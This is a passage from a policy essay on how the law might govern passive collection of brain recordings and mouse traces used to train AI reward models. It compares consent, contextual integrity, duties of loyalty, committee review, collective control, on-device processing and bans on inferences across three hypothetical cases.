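Supporters of source-based rules point to what brain recordings may reveal in future. In Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*, Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asks what companies will be able to read in five years from data they collect today. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices can already infer attention, emotion and even sexual orientation. Santaniello and colleagues' results with new people make this claim look optimistic, but Kipp's question doesn't depend on what decoders can do now.

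People also have less control over their brain activity than over most of what they disclose. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) warns that collecting neural data could bypass a person's consciousness. This is a good reason to protect brain recordings, but it also applies to many other signals. Few people can control the size of their pupils, and most don't think about where they leave the mouse while reading a chatbot's answer.

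### A mouse trace and a brain recording

Suppose a website logs a woman's mouse movements while she reads two answers, and an earpiece records her brain activity. The companies behind the website and the earpiece each conclude, with 64% confidence, that she preferred answer A. Each stores the entry "A over B" and uses it to train a reward model.

Under Connecticut's law, the earpiece's maker needs her consent because the earpiece measured her brain activity. The neural-data rule doesn't apply to the website, even though the two entries are identical. Victory notes that moving a mouse could technically produce neural data if a definition includes the peripheral nervous system, since nerves move the hand. But Montana's definition expressly excludes movement, and a definition that covered it would also cover typing.

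A use-based rule could require consent before any company infers people's reactions in order to train AI. It would treat the two companies alike, which seems right for this use because the woman didn't mean to give either company a judgement and both used it to train AI. A source-based rule also gives companies a reason to switch from EEG to mouse tracking, which people are even less likely to notice.

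If neither company trains anything and both keep the raw data for five years, the mouse trace might one day reveal a tremor, but the brain recording could reveal much more. A rule about inferences doesn't apply until someone makes one, and by then a hacker may have copied the recording. A source-based rule applies as soon as the sensor is on, and it is easier to enforce because an inspector can find the electrodes in an earpiece but can't tell from the outside what a company infers on its servers.

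Use-based rules can also become too broad. Online shops infer preferences from every click, and a rule that covered all such inferences would lead to many new consent requests. Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that if the law ignores inferences, companies can avoid its protections by inferring sensitive facts from ordinary data, but if it counts them, almost any data may become sensitive. A narrower rule might cover only reactions that people didn't mean to communicate. That would exclude a purchase or a rating and include both the mouse trace and the brain recording, though courts would have to decide whether it covered clicks.

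Lawmakers could require both consent for recording and keeping brain activity, because of what it may later reveal, and separate consent for training AI on unintended reactions, whatever sensor picked them up. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some state bills define neural data to include information derived from behaviour, while others exclude it.

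Delaware's new law partly combines the two approaches. It requires consent for neural data and treats inferences from other data as sensitive when a company uses them "to reveal or identify" something in a sensitive category. If the website used mouse movements to work out that the woman was depressed, it would probably need her consent, just as the earpiece's maker would. But her preference between two answers is not in a sensitive category, so the website could still train on it without asking her.

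## If consent is not enough, what else could make the collection legitimate?

A law that requires separate consent for recording and for training still relies on people understanding both uses and remembering them months later. Critics of consent draw two different conclusions from this.

One answer is that the earpiece's maker needs the wearer's consent but must also meet other conditions. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that consent works for surgery, even though most patients can't judge the risks, because they trust a framework of "supporting assurances", such as doctors' long training, certification and oversight by their peers. People who accept a website's terms have no comparable assurances.

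The other conclusion is that the collection's legitimacy depends on whether it is fair or valuable, and that a person's agreement is at most one consideration. Sheehan and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that some uses of health data may serve the public interest enough to outweigh the need for any consent.

If consent is necessary, a chatbot's maker can't train on a customer's reactions when she refuses, however well it protects them. But if consent is the wrong test, the maker might be allowed to use them anyway, as long as the training was safe and useful enough. Anyone who holds that view has to say what would justify overriding her refusal, and improving a chatbot is a much weaker reason than curing a disease.

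### The case that little is wrong

Both conclusions assume that passive collection needs a justification, but its defenders can deny this. A comedian drops a joke when the audience goes quiet, and a teacher slows down when the class looks lost. Neither asks for formal consent first, and the audience and the class are better off. Defenders could argue that the earpiece does the same thing with better instruments. The wearer's reactions improve a product she uses, they make up 0.001% of the data, and no employee looks at her in particular.

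Refusing the data also has drawbacks. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose models trained on large collections of brain recordings. One of them, BrainWave, needed only five further examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. Such models improve with more data, and consumer devices record everyday activity that a clinic can't reproduce. Sheehan and colleagues consider it a harm in itself not to use data that researchers already hold.

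Scale is one reason the comparison with the comedian is weaker than it looks. Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that ten people glancing into a shopper's cart on ten occasions is not the same as one party recording and storing its contents. A comedian hears one evening's laughter, while the maker gets 2,920 hours of one person's reactions. The number of customers also matters, even if the risk to each is small. If the recordings harm one customer in a thousand, a maker with 100,000 customers harms 100 people. That rate may be acceptable, as it is for many medicines, but people take medicines for their own benefit, whereas the training mainly benefits others.

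Recordings also last. The comedian has forgotten most of the faces by morning, but a company can reanalyze a stored recording years later with a better decoder.

Finally, the audience can see the comedian. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. People can look back at a passer-by but can't see who is behind a camera, though the cameras' defenders say that any passer-by could have seen the same thing. The imbalance can be greater with brain recordings. According to The Transmitter, the free licence that Guido Girardi chose for his Emotiv headset gave him no access to his own recordings, which stayed in the company's cloud even if a user deleted the account.

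These replies apply to a company that keeps a long record of each person and can use it for other things, but not to every unnoticed measurement. Suppose a website logs mouse movements for a day to find a button that people keep missing, then keeps only the totals. The website has no lasting record of any one person, and the defender seems right that little is wrong with this.

### The norms of the setting

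Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Patients expect a doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist but not to sell that information to a marketing company. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) points out that privacy in this sense differs from individual control over data, which consent forms are supposed to provide.

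To apply the theory, an analyst identifies five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. In the earpiece case, the information is about the wearer, her device sends it to the maker, it consists of her reactions to what she hears, and the terms are that she agreed once. Consent is one possible term, alongside others such as confidentiality or a legal requirement, so it settles only part of whether the flow is legitimate. If the maker passed the same recordings to an insurer, the change of recipient alone might make the flow wrong.

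The method can be used in practice. *A Window into the Soul* (2017) applied a version of it to remote body sensors in an American shopping mall. It treated any change in the people involved, the type of data or the terms as a sign of a possible violation. Nissenbaum adds that US privacy rules for health and financial information already contain all five elements.

Contextual integrity also covers cases that a consent form would miss. Hanley and colleagues report that Emotiv, which specialises in neuromarketing and consumer wellness, trained a model on its own data and EEG from Temple University Hospital. Under contextual integrity, this use raises a privacy question even though the hospital's dataset was public, because recordings made in a hospital went to a company with different purposes.

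The theory is most useful for inferences. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) points out that a company can infer something it shouldn't even when every flow of data is appropriate. Nissenbaum argues that the norms should depend on what the company infers. If a health insurer buys a fitness tracker's data and predicts who has heart disease, it can't treat the predictions as casually as step counts. Likewise, if a device's maker collected recordings to rate a chatbot's answers and used them to estimate that the wearer was depressed, the norms for medical information would apply to that estimate.

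But it isn't clear which setting an earpiece belongs to. It may play music on the bus and carry a call from an oncologist an hour later, and there are no settled norms for headphones that record the brain. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no real precedent, and in those cases she would weigh the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. This is sensible, but the earpiece's maker and its critics will disagree about all three.

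Established norms can also be bad. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) cites the complaint that the "inherent conservatism" of Nissenbaum's theory lets people justify harmful technologies that follow such norms. If every headphone company trained on brain activity for ten years, the practice would start to look normal. Nissenbaum's defence is that established norms are only presumed to be legitimate, and an evaluation can overturn them.

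She raises a harder problem herself. Raw data such as mouse clicks have no meaning until somebody interprets them, so no norm covers them. The same seems true of an EEG trace. She suggests that society may have to tighten the rules once people learn what such data reveal, as Americans did with Social Security numbers.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers may not use what they learn about their patients and clients against them. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that online companies should owe their users similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". Solove includes a duty to put people's interests first among those that would come with murky consent. A court or regulator would enforce such a duty by looking at what the company did with the data, regardless of what its terms allowed.

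Suppose the maker finds that the wearer agrees to purchases more readily when she is tired. If it owed her a duty of loyalty, it couldn't time its subscription offers for eleven at night, even if she had accepted a clause about "personalised offers". Nor could it have the assistant upset her to get a clearer reaction. The advantage of such a duty is that it doesn't depend on her attention. If she has forgotten about the recording by month seven, she won't use her power to withdraw, but the maker still owes her the same duty.

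The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that company directors already owe duties to their shareholders, who profit from the uses of data that a duty of loyalty to users would rule out. This objection isn't decisive, since companies also have to obey safety laws that cost their shareholders money. But it is much harder to measure whether a company has been loyal than whether a plug overheats.

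Legislators have imposed the duty where the conflict of interest is smallest. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires certain intermediaries to act in people's best interests when helping them exercise their data rights, but it does not require this of a company like the earpiece's maker.

A modest duty of loyalty would only forbid the maker from using the recordings against the wearer. It would rule out the late-night offers but probably allow ordinary training, which does her little harm. But a wearer may not want to help build a chatbot even if doing so doesn't harm her, so a duty of loyalty can't replace asking her.

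### Review of each new use

Sheehan and colleagues want participants to consent to a process for deciding how their data is used, instead of to each use. An independent governing body would approve or reject each new use in light of the original purpose. It would ask participants for consent again in special circumstances, such as a change in who can access the data. One of their examples is UK Biobank, which set out to recruit 500,000 people.

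For the earpiece, a committee could assess the depression classifier and its error rates when the engineers proposed it, which would be a better time to decide. The wearer wouldn't have to follow any of this.

When a developer trains a model on recordings collected on different terms, such a committee could use a rule suggested by Hanley and colleagues. They propose that the strictest terms should govern the whole model until somebody works out a better answer. If some people allowed their recordings to be used only for research into treatments, the model would be limited to that research, even if everyone else had allowed commercial use.

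Committees already control access to many sensitive research datasets. But Hanley and colleagues point out that applications take time, the criteria are often unclear, and the process favours institutions that can afford administrators and lawyers.

Companies, however, can ignore committees they appoint. In 2022, most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced a plan for Taser-armed drones that a majority of the board had advised against. A committee for the earpiece would need members the maker couldn't dismiss and the power to stop a project. The wearer would still need to be able to leave, since a committee may approve something she objects to.

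### Deciding together

Employees who refuse individually can do little about a model trained on their colleagues' data, as Meta's programme showed. Collective arrangements let people set terms for the whole model.

In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council could insist that recording is voluntary, that managers never learn who refused, and that volunteers get extra pay.

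People outside a workplace could use a data trust, in which trustees manage data or rights over it and have a legal duty to the people the data came from. They could also use a cooperative, which its members own. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members store their health data and choose which research projects may use it, and the members govern the organisation together.

Hanley and colleagues favour collective arrangements partly because the obvious alternative, paying people individually for their brain data, might push poorer people into selling something they would rather keep private. A collective could negotiate other benefits, such as cheaper access to the resulting products.

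The main objection to collective control is that a majority can agree to something a minority hates. The EU's Court of Justice limited this danger in December 2024, when it held that workplace agreements on employees' data must still meet the GDPR's general requirements. Collective control is also hard to organise among customers who never meet, and wearers who have forgotten about the recording won't take part in decisions about it.

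### Keeping the signal on the device

The earpiece could decode brain activity on the device, send the maker only the result and discard the raw signal. The maker then couldn't misuse the recordings, because it would never receive them.

Zander Labs' *Critical milestone with fully integrated brain-computer interface system* (2026), a press release, describes a working demonstration of the first step. A chip estimated the user's mental workload from EEG, and a screen layout changed in response. The company says all the neural processing took place locally. In a report, the UN Secretary-General warns that state authorities may get hold of neural data from consumer devices or use it as evidence, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). If the recording is deleted after local processing, the police can't demand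 it, so people are protected from the state as well as the company.

But a maker that trains a shared chatbot would still have to collect the wearer's decoded preferences. It could learn less about her by collecting only totals, such as "preferred the shorter answer in 60% of comparisons", instead of a log of what she heard and when. Totals would give it a cruder training signal.

Discarding the raw signal also makes mistakes harder to find. Hanley and colleagues cite tests in which a program that detects Parkinson's disease from EEG was right 81% of the time for men and 64% for women. Researchers could compare the two groups because they had the recordings. If an earpiece misread women's reactions and deleted the raw signal every few seconds, its maker might train the assistant on those errors for years without noticing.

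### Forbidding some inferences

The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work treats some inferences as wrong whether or not people agree to them. The Secretary-General's report recommends similar bans for justice systems. Inside BCI says the coercive uses it would prohibit include lie detection from brain activity and decoders said to read thoughts, intentions or memories. The report's recommendations don't bind governments.

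A regulator can also forbid one use of the data while allowing others. According to MedCity News, the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in 2020 on condition that Google kept Fitbit health data separate and didn't use it for targeted advertising. Fitbit owners didn't have to read or refuse anything to get this protection. However, it came from competition law, so it depended on one company buying another.

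Bans on certain inferences help most when people would find it hard to say no, as employees might. But they also stop people from agreeing to things they want, such as a warning that their depression is returning. Companies can also evade a ban by relabeling a forbidden inference as a permitted one.

*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) points out that rules about where companies may use emotion recognition don't settle who has the final say on what a person felt where it is allowed. The paper proposes requiring companies to disclose what emotion a device attributed to someone, and with what confidence, and to let that person correct or reject it.

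With the earpiece, this would let the wearer correct the maker's conclusions as well as delete them. But if she checks each one, the maker ends up with her considered opinion, which is explicit feedback. That would be fairer to her, but the maker would lose much of the convenience that led it to record her brain activity.

### The European Group on Ethics

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argues that systems for collecting and reusing brain data could infer hidden mental states, adapt to people and shape their thinking through continuous feedback. It considers this a separate problem from protecting each person's data, and one that a focus on individuals' data misses. In its statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group calls these systems "neuro-AI infrastructures", a term that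 covers the devices, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions involved.

ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the five recommendations:

- Define and strengthen the protection of neurodata, and of inferences drawn from them, in EU data protection law.
- Develop brain foundation models and the systems around them responsibly.
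- Protect people from disproportionate control where others use such data or inferences in decisions with serious consequences.
- Build public-interest capacity in Europe to govern these systems.
- Review whether the EU's existing rules are adequate for them.

The argument applies well to the earpiece. The maker has power over the wearer because it owns the sensor, the decoder and the assistant, which together let it provoke reactions and respond to them. A rule about stored data wouldn't change that. The first recommendation would also help with the depression classifier, since it covers inferences as well as recordings.

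The five recommendations are mostly tasks for European institutions, though, and a company could agree with all of them without changing its sign-up screen. The group says that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it asks for governance in proportion to present and plausible future capabilities. For now, that favours limits on what data companies store and combine over elaborate rules about reading people's thoughts.

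### Three cases compared

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to three people. A university pays a volunteer to read a chatbot's answers for two hours while wearing an EEG cap, and the researchers train a reward model on the recordings. A customer wears an earpiece for a year under its original terms. An employee has to wear the same earpiece at work, and her employer uses it to train an assistant on whether staff are satisfied with its answers.

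| Test | Paid laboratory volunteer | Earpiece customer | Employee recorded at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent alone | Valid if she understands and can leave without penalty | Doubtful once she forgets the recording | Not free, because she can't refuse |
| Little is wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable if the maker keeps little about her | Hard to defend, given the employer's power |
| Contextual integrity | Fits the norms of research | No settled norms, so weigh interests and purposes | Tells an employer more than work normally does |
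| Duty of loyalty | Researchers stop if she is distressed | Training may continue, but not exploiting her moods | No use in decisions about her pay or job |
| Committee review | Usually in place already | Needs a body independent of the maker | Needs staff among its members |
| Collective decision | Little need for so short a session | Hard to organise | A union or works council can negotiate |
| On-device limits | May prevent researchers from checking results | Remove much of the risk from stored recordings | Help only if managers can't see the output |
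| Bans on inferences | Unlikely to apply | Could rule out depression screening | Rule out inferring satisfaction in the EU |

The volunteer's session can pass all of these tests. She knows what it is for, it ends after two hours, and a committee has reviewed the plan. Her pay doesn't change this unless it is so high that she ignores the risks, or the researchers withhold it if she leaves early. The employee's case, as it stands, doesn't easily pass any of the tests. A works council might negotiate something better, but in the EU even a unanimous council couldn't approve the inference about satisfaction.

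These approaches differ most in the customer's case. A duty not to harm her would allow the training to continue after she had forgotten about it, and a committee might approve it too. Someone who thinks consent is necessary would want the maker to remind her first. Bans would allow the training and prevent only particular inferences, such as the one about depression.

Loyalty and contextual integrity can also conflict. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may have to report an infectious disease against a patient's wishes, because protecting public health is one of the purposes of medicine. A strict duty to put the patient first would weigh against reporting it. If the maker discovered that its recordings could predict strokes, a committee might want to keep the recordings for research, but under on-device limits they would already have been deleted.

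The maker could avoid part of this last conflict by discarding nearly everyone's raw signals on the device and paying a few hundred customers who agree to let it keep theirs for a fixed period. An independent committee could use those recordings to check the decoder for errors and to judge proposals for new research. The paid customers would be in much the same position as the laboratory volunteer, and the others could listen to their music without leaving a year of brain activity on the maker's servers.
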